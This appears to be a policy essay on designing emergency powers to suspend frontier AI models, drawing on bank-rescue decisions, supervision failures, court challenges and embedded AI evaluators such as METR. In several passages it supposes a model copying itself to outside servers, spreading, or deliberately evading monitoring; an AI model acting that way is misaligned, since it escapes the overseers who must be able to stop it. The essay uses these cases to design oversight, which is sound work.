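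Rules on removing officials matter most for preventing abuse. To prevent honest mistakes, it helps if the officials who vote have different evidence and different jobs, even if one president appointed them all. The FDIC worries about its insurance fund and the Federal Reserve about credit, so they have some reason to disagree about a rescue.

### Whether several approvals take too long

The financial record gives little support to the usual objection that multiple sign-offs take too long in a crisis. Officials needed only a few days for each decision in 2008, and in 2023 the formal approvals took about 8 percent of the time between the closure of Silicon Valley Bank and the secretary's decision. Staff spent most of the rest gathering evidence and writing it up, and a single decision-maker would have needed much of that work too.

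Missing officials can cause more trouble than deliberation. When the Federal Reserve first voted to help Bear Stearns, only four of its governors were available, so it had to use a special rule for missing members. An AI law could avoid this problem by naming a deputy for each voter in advance.

But the record contains less evidence about disagreement. The agencies wanted broadly the same thing in both crises, so none withheld its agreement while the others thought a collapse was hours away. The clearest veto came in November 2020, when the Treasury secretary refused to extend several of the Federal Reserve's lending programmes. Those programmes had been running for months and the markets had time to adjust, so the refusal was far less dangerous than one at the start of a panic would be.

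Even a quick vote would be too slow for a model that was copying itself to new computers, so an AI law would need a faster first step.

### One official first, then several

Congress could let one official order a 72-hour suspension and have several bodies decide whether to extend it. The bodies might be the Commerce Department's AI testers, the Energy Department's national laboratories and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, with two of the three having to agree to an extension. Each would need its own access to the model and should record a provisional view before seeing the others' views.

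In the earlier example, with 100 alarms of which 10 are real, the first official would suspend nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones. If the three bodies then judged independently, they would extend about 8.7 of the nine justified suspensions and only 0.25 of the nine mistaken ones. Over 400 alarms, there would be about one long mistaken shutdown, compared with 36 if the first official could also make the long-term decision alone.

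The first official would still miss one in ten real emergencies. Congress could let the three bodies order a suspension themselves when that official declines to act. If they reviewed every alarm this way, they would miss only 2.8 percent of real emergencies, but mistaken long orders would rise to about 2.5 per 100 alarms.

The FRONTIER Act has the two stages but not the extra voters. The U.S. House text provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, but they would advise only on licences for the private organisations that verify developers' safety work. Congress could give similar panels a vote on extending an order. The verifiers would be less suitable because, although the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry, the Under Secretary could revoke their licences.

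A serious objection to the two-stage design is that its arithmetic assumes the later voters would judge independently. They would inherit a suspended model, a public alarm and a file written by the first official's staff. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so all three bodies might rely on the same specialists. It would also take some courage to vote to restart a model that a cabinet secretary had just called a catastrophic danger. If the later voters followed the first official, they would extend all nine mistaken suspensions.

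A deadlock could also put a dangerous model back online. In finance, nothing happens unless officials agree, and the same default for AI would mean that a suspension ends if too few officials vote to keep it. The opposite default would be worse, because an official could then keep a model offline indefinitely by making sure the panel never had enough members to meet. The empty seats at the FDIC suggest this is a realistic worry. Ending the suspension by default is safer if the law also sets a date for the vote and lets the deputies take part.

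Critics could add that more signatures make it harder to know whom to blame. If a suspension shuts down hospital software by mistake, Congress can question the one secretary who ordered it, but four officials could blame one another. Separate written votes would reduce this problem because each body would have to give its own reasons.

These objections justify limiting the number of voters, but not leaving a shutdown of several months to one person. Requiring two votes out of three would catch many honest mistakes, provided the voters had their own evidence. It would do much less to stop a president who wanted to punish a developer and was willing to fire anyone who refused to help. To guard against that, Congress would have to give the decision on extensions to someone outside the president's control, most obviously a judge.

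## Continuous supervision as the source of evidence

Votes from several bodies catch mistakes only if the voters have good evidence, and a crisis leaves little time to collect it. Bank regulators begin collecting it years earlier. Every insured bank has a main federal supervisor, whose examiners study its accounts and visit its offices while it is still healthy. Congress has given no agency the same access to AI developers, although Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators in.

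### What bank supervisors hold

Banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, which supervisors read between visits. As GAO explains, examiners must generally carry out a full on-site examination of each bank at least once a year. At large, complex banks they work throughout the year, reviewing one part of the business after another.

Examiners score a bank on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

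- capital adequacy, or how large a loss the bank could absorb;
- asset quality, or how likely borrowers are to repay it;
- management;
- earnings;
- liquidity, or whether it could pay customers who wanted their money back;
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates.

Scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners also give an overall score, which is a judgement and not an average. Supervisors keep the scores confidential, partly because publishing a bad one could start a run on the bank.

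Examiners also write down the problems they want a bank to fix. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary problem a "matter requiring attention" and a serious one a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank does too little, its supervisor can take enforcement action, which ranges from an informal agreement to a formal order or a fine.

A 2012 rule required banks with at least $50 billion of assets to give the FDIC a resolution plan explaining how the agency could wind up the bank. In November 2018 the FDIC postponed the next round of plans while it revised the rule. Silicon Valley Bank ended that year with $56 billion of assets.

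These materials were of very unequal use in March 2023:

| Material | Use over the weekend |
|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | Showed which other banks relied on uninsured deposits, but the figures were ten weeks old |
| Direct contact with banks | Gave officials current withdrawals and cash, the best evidence that the run was spreading |
| Ratings | Helped to show which banks were sound enough for emergency loans |
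| Written findings | Explained what was wrong at the two failed banks, but not what their failure would do to others |
| Resolution plans | Could have helped in finding a buyer, but had little bearing on contagion |

Supervisors therefore collected the most useful evidence that weekend instead of finding it in the files. They could do this because they already knew whom to call at each bank and had a legal right to an answer.

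### Deciding without a supervisor

The rescue of AIG in 2008 suggests that supervision was not what made the decision so fast. FSOC designation did not yet exist, and no agency had a full view of AIG's exposures. State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings institutions, was formally responsible for the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. It was poorly equipped to supervise a global insurer that had also sold vast amounts of protection against defaults on mortgage securities.

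The Federal Reserve still approved its first loan to AIG within days, but officials had no reliable idea of how much the company would need. They began with $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion. Part of the increase came from the worsening crisis, which no supervisor could have measured in advance, but officials were also learning about the company as they rescued it.

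Officials can decide quickly without continuous supervision of companies, but they are more likely to misjudge the size of the problem. In finance, they can often correct an underestimate later by lending more. Officials who shut down one copy of a dangerous AI model without knowing about the others might not be able to correct their mistake.

### What supervisors knew about the two banks

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank did have supervisors, who had found the main weaknesses years before the run. The ratings hardly showed it:

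| Rating | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | March 11, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Already closed |
| Silicon Valley Bank, liquidity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Already closed |
| Signature, overall | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unfinished | 5 |
| Signature, liquidity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Unfinished | 5 |

In 2018, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco noted that Silicon Valley Bank's funding was concentrated and that depositors could withdraw it at short notice. In 2020 they found that the bank's stress tests gave no insight into a cash crisis lasting 30 days or less, and the run that later destroyed the bank lasted less than two days.

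A closer review in August 2021 found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's liquidity stress tests, risk limits and plan for raising emergency cash. Examiners still left the liquidity rating at 1, the best possible, for another ten months, then lowered it only to 2. The market risk rating stayed at 2 throughout, even though examiners wrote in November 2022 that the bank's interest rate simulations were unreliable. By the end of that year, the bank's unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity equalled 89 percent of its highest-quality capital.

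According to GAO, examiners issued 68 findings to the bank between 2018 and its failure, 15 of them about liquidity or risk management. When the bank failed, 31 findings were still open, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. In May 2022 examiners had given the bank seven more months to deal with one of the most urgent findings. That August they said they would draw up an informal agreement requiring the bank to fix its management and liquidity problems. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed almost seven months later.

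The FDIC was somewhat tougher on Signature's liquidity, which it rated 3 from 2019, but it kept the overall rating at 2. One serious finding from 2019, about the bank's plans for a cash emergency, was still open when the bank failed more than three years later. FDIC staff told GAO that managers sometimes reported a problem as fixed when examiners' tests showed that it was not. The FDIC was considering stronger action for the second quarter of 2023. On March 11, the day before the bank closed, it cut the overall rating from 2 to 5 and told the bank that it intended to take formal enforcement action.

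GAO, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC all published reviews on April 28, 2023, and all three found that supervisors had been too slow. Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. He partly blamed a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision. The FDIC's reviewers thought the agency could have escalated sooner, and reported that staff shortages had delayed its examinations of Signature. GAO wrote that the San Francisco examiners and the FDIC had not acted with urgency.

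Officials could not tell from all this information when a run would start or how fast it would move. The FDIC supervised Signature, yet learned from the Federal Reserve on Friday afternoon that the bank was overdrawn. Signature's own managers had trouble working out how much they needed to borrow.

Faster escalation might not have saved either bank. By the middle of 2022, interest rates had already risen, and no agreement with examiners could have reversed Silicon Valley Bank's losses on its bonds. But the bank had not put enough collateral in place to borrow what it needed from the Federal Reserve, and examiners had been criticising its emergency funding plan since 2021. Forcing it to prepare and test a better plan would at least have given officials more time.

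### The trigger that measured the wrong thing

Congress had already acted against slow supervision in 1991, when it created prompt corrective action, a system that requires regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls below set levels. But a bank can run out of cash long before it reports a shortage of capital. Signature Bank's cash fell from $30 billion to $6 billion during 2022, while its most recent capital rating was a satisfactory 2.

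In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers tied to specific unsafe practices. The regulators considered them but added none. A rule that required action after a steep fall in cash, or after a serious finding had stayed open for a year, would have forced a decision about Signature Bank well before March 2023. It would also have produced some false alarms, since banks can reduce their cash for good reasons.

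### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest thing to a resident bank examiner at an AI company is a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such a team ongoing access like an employee's, citing as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that the access had begun. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

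Being inside the company matters because tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but bank supervisors send examiners on site for much the same reason.

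METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses free computing credits from the companies. This makes it more financially independent than many bank supervisors, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises. But AI companies can end METR's access, which banks cannot do to their examiners.

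The strongest argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the blogger SE Gyges (2026), is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The post also objects that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, which helps, but disclosure does not prevent Anthropic from removing it.

The companies also have a say in what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older Anthropic terms, which let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had based the review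 only on the company's own internal report.

Deeper access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. The public therefore knows more about METR's work than it ever knows about a bank's rating, but an official who read only the published assessment could not check its reasoning. The published assessment might be enough to prompt an investigation, but it is a weak basis for suspending a model.

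OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study of long-term trends, but it may make a warning about a model that is already misbehaving useless.

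### Government assessments and licensed verifiers

The government also tests models itself. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified assessments, which give officials the evidence directly, as the NSA's tests of unreleased models do. This is the most direct way for a test to inform a decision, but outsiders see neither the results nor the standard officials applied, and cannot tell how many warnings officials ignored.

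The FRONTIER Act would require each of the very largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could redact the public version, but the department could demand the original and the evidence behind it. This would solve the problem with METR's October assessment, at least for officials.

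| Arrangement | Who pays | What outsiders may not see | Who gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Evidence that Anthropic redacts | Anthropic, and the public through METR's reports |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Donors, in METR's case | Confidential information, or findings that OpenAI asks to delay | OpenAI, and the public through the assessors' reports |
| Classified assessments | The government | The results | Officials in the executive branch |
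| FRONTIER Act verifiers (proposed) | The developer | Trade secrets and security details | The Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours of a finding of imminent risk |

Developers choose their own verifiers, which is a weakness because a strict verifier might lose business. In a separate audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the bill bars them from tying the auditor's pay to the results, but it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

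Verifiers have a good reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This threat may make some verifiers too cautious, but it counteracts the temptation to please the client.

### When a warning has to reach the Secretary

Of these arrangements, only the 72-hour referral has a fixed deadline for warning an official who could order a shutdown, but its wording leaves three gaps.

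The verifier has three days to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk, counted from when it determines that the risk exists, not from when it first sees the evidence. Suppose a verifier finds signs on June 1 that a model has copied itself to outside servers, and spends ten days confirming it. The verifier then has from June 11 until June 14 to tell the Secretary. Those three days alone are longer than the entire financial crisis determination took in March 2023.

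The verifier must also find that the model lacks "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, this depends on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who saw an imminent danger but thought the model's benefits were greater would have no duty to refer it. The Secretary, who answers to the president and Congress, should make that judgement, not a firm the developer hired.

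The referral clause sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. A warning could sit in the department for months, as the findings about Signature did at the FDIC.

The bill already sets better deadlines for developers, who must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has happened. They must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could hold verifiers to the same standard and shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a model appears to be spreading. It could then give the Secretary two days to issue an order or record in writing why none was needed.

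An earlier deadline would produce more false alarms, and too many warnings can hide the important ones. Most of the 68 findings at Silicon Valley Bank were unrelated to the weaknesses that destroyed it. Congress could limit the automatic duty to a short list of events, such as unauthorised copying of a model, deliberate evasion of monitoring, or a developer's failure to fix a serious problem by an agreed date. Evaluators could report everything else on the ordinary schedule.

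The same duty should cover embedded evaluators like METR, whose staff may well see the first signs of trouble. No federal law currently requires them to warn the government. They would also need protection, because a company could otherwise respond to a warning by ending their access.

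## What courts have done with emergency findings

Good evidence helps officials act in time and gives judges a basis for reviewing their decisions. In finance, judges have usually seen that evidence late. One court overturned a designation 15 months after it was made, and another declared the terms of a rescue loan illegal almost seven years after the loan.

### What a judge can ask

A judge can ask whether the law allowed an action at all. When the FDIC guaranteed the debt of a whole industry in 2008, a court could have asked whether the phrase "an insured depository institution" can cover thousands of institutions, a question that evidence about the panic would not have settled.

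A judge can also ask whether officials made a reasonable finding on the evidence they had. In American law, a finding that fails this test is "arbitrary and capricious". Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety rules, officials must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. The judge does not decide again whether a firm is dangerous. But officials cannot defend themselves with reasons they thought of later, so if they kept a poor record, they may lose a case they could otherwise have won.

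### MetLife's challenge to its designation

The insurer MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, less than a month after the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it. The Council had concluded that MetLife's failure could hurt the firms exposed to it and force the company to sell assets into falling markets. It also feared that regulators and courts would have to untangle "a vast web of intercompany agreements", according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard. MetLife called the Council's reasoning "unsupported guesswork", Courthouse News reported.

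On March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation. She agreed that MetLife was the kind of company the Council could designate but found the process "fatally flawed", as the law firm Simpson Thacher recounts in Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). She gave three main reasons:

- **Likelihood.** The Council's 2012 guidance had promised to consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress. In MetLife's case the Council simply assumed the distress and looked at what would follow.
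- **Severity.** The guidance required damage serious enough to harm the wider economy. The Council described how losses might spread but never estimated how large they would be.
- **Cost.** The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider costs.

The law firm Dechert, which had represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in support of MetLife, thought it obvious that the Council had to consider cost, since it could not otherwise know whether designation did more harm than good. Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling. The government appealed.

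Critics of the ruling had a good argument from the text. The test in Dodd-Frank is whether a firm's distress "could" threaten the financial system, so regulators can arguably assume the distress. The word "appropriate" also appears in a clause about extra "risk-related factors", and a firm's compliance costs are not obviously a risk to anyone else. Collyer's reasoning about the guidance was stronger, because an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and explain it.

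The appeals court never decided who was right, because the Council dropped its appeal in 2018 under a new administration. The next year, the Council wrote Collyer's points about likelihood and cost into its guidance.

The case also shows why an agency might avoid writing detailed rules for itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, each method the Commerce Department published for judging catastrophic risks would give a developer another possible ground to sue, so a cautious Secretary might publish none.

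### The AIG shareholders' case

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011 over the terms of the insurer's rescue. Starr, which was run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, objected to the 79.9 percent stake that the government had demanded in return for its loan. According to Compass Lexecon (2017), a consultancy that worked for the government on the case, Starr wanted more than $40 billion for itself and other shareholders.

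According to the law firm Mintz (2017), Starr argued that Section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve lend money but not take shares as payment. Starr also accused the government of engineering a reverse stock split, which merges several shares into one, to avoid a shareholder vote on converting the stake into common stock.

In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims agreed with the first complaint, ruling that the government had committed an illegal exaction, meaning it had taken property it had no legal right to demand. But he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders were better off with a fifth of a surviving company. He rejected the claim about the stock split.

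In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. In separate opinions, Prost and Wallach (2017) concluded that Starr lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The government had taken the stake from AIG, so only AIG could sue over it, and AIG's board had decided in January 2013 not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

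Nearly ten years after the loan, no ruling had settled whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the shares. A suspended AI developer could more easily show a loss, because it would have been earning money from the model. But if the developer chose not to sue, its shareholders would probably be barred by the same rule that defeated Starr.

### Why nobody has challenged a bank determination

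No court appears to have ruled on whether a determination under the systemic risk exception was valid. The people most directly affected by a rescue have little reason to object, because depositors get their money and shareholders of the failed bank would lose their investment even if officials didn't use the exception.

Other banks probably have the best claim to standing, because they pay the special assessment. A bank charged $10 million could argue that it owed nothing because the determination behind the charge was unlawful. But it would be suing its own regulator over a rescue that may have protected it from a run.

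The closest case came from Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company, which sued the FDIC for about $1.9 billion that it had on deposit at the bank. The FDIC had withheld the money after announcing that all depositors would be protected. The company is trying to benefit from the determination and does not dispute that it was lawful.

### A court decision in 24 hours

The orderly liquidation authority is the only one of the four financial powers that can require a judge's approval before officials act. If the failing company's board accepts receivership, no judge is involved. If it objects, Dodd-Frank sets out these steps:

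1. The Treasury secretary files a petition under seal in the federal district court in Washington. Anyone who recklessly discloses it can go to prison for up to five years, because news of the petition could start a run.
2. The judge holds a confidential hearing, at which the company can oppose the petition.
3. The judge considers whether two of the secretary's findings are arbitrary and capricious: that the firm is a financial company as the law defines it, and that it is in default or in danger of default.
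4. The judge has 24 hours to rule. If the judge rejects the petition, the secretary can correct it and file again immediately.
5. If the judge has not ruled when the 24 hours are up, the law treats the petition as granted and the liquidation begins.

The company then has 30 days to appeal, but no court may halt the liquidation in the meantime.

The judge's one-day review is narrow. It does not cover the finding that the company's failure would harm financial stability, although that finding is the reason for using the power. One day is probably enough to establish that a company has missed payments, but it is far too short to value a company like Lehman, since experts still disagree about whether Lehman was solvent. A judge who could not decide might let the time run out, and the government would then win without a ruling on its evidence.

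Approval by default makes some sense in finance, because a failing company can lose its remaining cash while a judge deliberates. Whether it gives the company a fair hearing is unresolved. Several states challenged the procedure, but an appeals court dismissed their claims in 2015 because the harm they feared was too speculative.

### Less deference on the law

Since MetLife's case, the Supreme Court has made it easier to challenge officials' reading of their own powers. For 40 years, under the Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide the best reading for themselves. The FDIC relied partly on *Chevron* to defend its 2008 guarantees, and could not do so now.

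*Loper Bright* matters less for findings of fact, which courts still review with deference. A judge would decide independently what "a single incident" means in the FRONTIER Act, but would ask only whether the Commerce Secretary reasonably found that a suspended model was likely to attack again. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it do what is "appropriate".

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA, the 1977 emergency economic powers law, does not authorise tariffs. The justices relied on their own reading of the law and did not decide whether the emergencies Trump had declared were real.

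The ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs took effect. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals. Importers could at least ask for refunds, whereas a court cannot restore the months a hospital spends without a piece of software.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 two courts reached opposite conclusions about an executive finding against Anthropic, an AI company. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted access to the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well.

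After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged. Hegseth relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
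|---|---|---|
| First ruling | March 26: blocks the designation for the time being | April 8: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Attitude to the security claim | Looked for evidence behind it | Gave the department more deference |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it. The government had since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not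 trust a company that criticised it in the press.

Lin also compared the finding with officials' conduct at the time. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Immediately after he called it a threat, his department was still negotiating a contract with it. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing without showing that the matter was urgent, and acted arbitrarily. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

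The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the other statute, under which Hegseth had excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile actors. The majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" and "deny" in the statute's definition of a risk have their ordinary meanings and require no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing to enforce terms that the department found too restrictive.

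The majority interpreted the statutory definition itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, and deferred only to the department's judgement about security. So a loosely worded trigger can still leave officials a lot of discretion. But the same court does not always side with the Defense Department. In August, a different panel, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), partly reversed a ruling against the Chinese drone maker DJI, which was challenging its inclusion on the department's list of "Chinese military companies".

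On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided when he wrote on November 20.

For Anthropic, the early rulings mattered almost as much as the final ones. After 17 days, the California court blocked the designation it was reviewing. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse a similar request, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial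 risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. The appeals court's main ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed, even on an expedited schedule.

### Which AI bill would get a judge involved in time

A court would have to move much faster than that to be a useful check on an AI emergency order. Existing and proposed procedures differ mainly in when a judge first sees the evidence and what happens before then.

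| | Earliest court review | Deadline for the court | Effect while the court considers the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC designation | After the final decision | None | The designation stands |
| Orderly liquidation | Before receivership begins | 24 hours | Receivership waits, then begins if the judge has not ruled |
| FRONTIER Act | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | A schedule within 10 days, but no deadline for a ruling | The order stands |
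| AI Kill Switch Act | As soon as the company petitions | None | The order stands unless the court pauses it |

If the company served with the FRONTIER Act order on March 1 sued on April 10, the day the order became final, the court would have until April 20 just to set a timetable, seven weeks after the shutdown. A case that took as long as Anthropic's petition would end in late October. By then the Secretary could have renewed the order twice, each time with a new finding for the court to examine.

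The bill also makes it hard for a court to pause an order. Judges usually consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, and what the public interest requires. Under the U.S. House text, the court could pause a final order only if it determined that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge with serious doubts about the order would have to leave the model offline until reaching that conclusion.

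The exception for constitutional claims may not help much either. It preserves claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer might instead argue that the law is valid but the Secretary used it to punish criticism, as Lin found that Hegseth had done with a different law. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear that claim anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by adding such claims to the exception.

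The AI Kill Switch Act gives a developer a better chance of an early hearing. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not require the company to wait for an answer before going to court. The appeals court would keep its ordinary power to pause the order. A challenge would take the same route that *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes for the supply chain law, a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The four weeks that Anthropic waited for a decision on its request for a pause are therefore a fair guide to what a developer could expect.

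The AI Kill Switch Act offers more useful review than the other bill. But both bills leave it to the developer to sue, and the developer may decide not to, as AIG's board did.

Congress could put the burden on the government instead. The Secretary could suspend a model for 72 hours without going to court, but would need a judge's approval to keep it offline longer. A judge would then see the evidence for every longer suspension, even if the developer did not object. The hearing could be closed, as in an orderly liquidation, but the suspension should end if the judge does not rule, which is the reverse of the default in a liquidation. That default is workable for AI because the model is already offline while the judge considers the case, whereas a failing bank keeps losing money.

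Surveillance law already works roughly this way. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop. This shows judges can handle secret evidence on a short deadline. However, normally only the government appears before that court, which approves nearly all applications. A court reviewing AI emergency orders should also hear from the developer.

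A judge could not determine in three days whether a model can help someone design a virus, but could check whether officials had written down their evidence before they acted, whether it concerned this model, and whether they had considered a milder restriction. If officials offered only a four-page memorandum written after they had acted, the judge would see its weakness on the first day.

The more serious danger is that a judge wrongly releases a harmful model. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping the suspension in force for another two or three days while the government appeals, and by letting the judge approve a narrower order than the Secretary requested. Some judges would still defer to almost any national security claim, so this review would catch unsupported orders more reliably than mistaken ones.

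## Moral hazard

People act on the emergency decisions they expect, even before officials make them. Depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to care whether their bank is sound, and the bank can then take more risk with their money. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when you expect someone else to bear the loss.

### How a likely rescue changes the sums

Suppose a company keeps $5 million above the insurance limit at a bank that has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year. If the bank failed, the company would lose 10 percent of that money. Its expected annual loss is 2 percent of 10 percent, or 0.2 percent, of the $5 million, which is $10,000. That is enough to justify paying someone to read the bank's accounts, or moving to a safer bank that pays slightly less interest.

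If the company thinks officials are 80 percent likely to protect every depositor, it expects to lose money in only a fifth of failures. Its expected loss then falls to 0.04 percent, or $2,000, which gives it little reason to monitor the bank.

The bank benefits too, because depositors charge it less for taking risks. Suppose it has $10 billion of such deposits and buys riskier assets that double its chance of failure. If depositors want enough extra interest to cover their expected loss, the sums are as follows:

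| | No rescue expected | Rescue 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 2% chance of failure | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| Expected loss, 4% chance of failure | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Extra interest the bank pays for doubling its risk | $20 million a year | $4 million a year |

Officials need not promise anything for this to happen. It is enough that depositors think a rescue likely.

### Whom officials protected

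In 2023 the FDIC protected depositors but not shareholders, bondholders or top managers. In 2008 officials kept firms such as Citigroup and AIG open, so bondholders avoided losses and shareholders kept at least part of their investment. The 2023 rescue therefore did less damage to the incentives of people who fund banks. As the Congressional Research Service argues, bondholders at other banks still have some reason to watch for risk.

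Bondholders supply only a small part of the money at a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $175 billion of deposits and $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. In August 2023, regulators proposed requiring banks with at least $100 billion of assets to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. GAO explains that holders of this debt have a reason to monitor the bank because they cannot withdraw their money quickly.

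### What the largest banks pay to borrow

Lenders who expect a rescue will accept less interest, so researchers look for signs of moral hazard in banks' borrowing costs. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) compared the bond yields of banking groups of different sizes from 2006 to 2013, using 42 statistical models that controlled for credit risk and other differences. All 42 showed that a group with $1 trillion of assets borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009 than one with $10 billion. For 2011 through 2013, more than half showed the larger group paying more.

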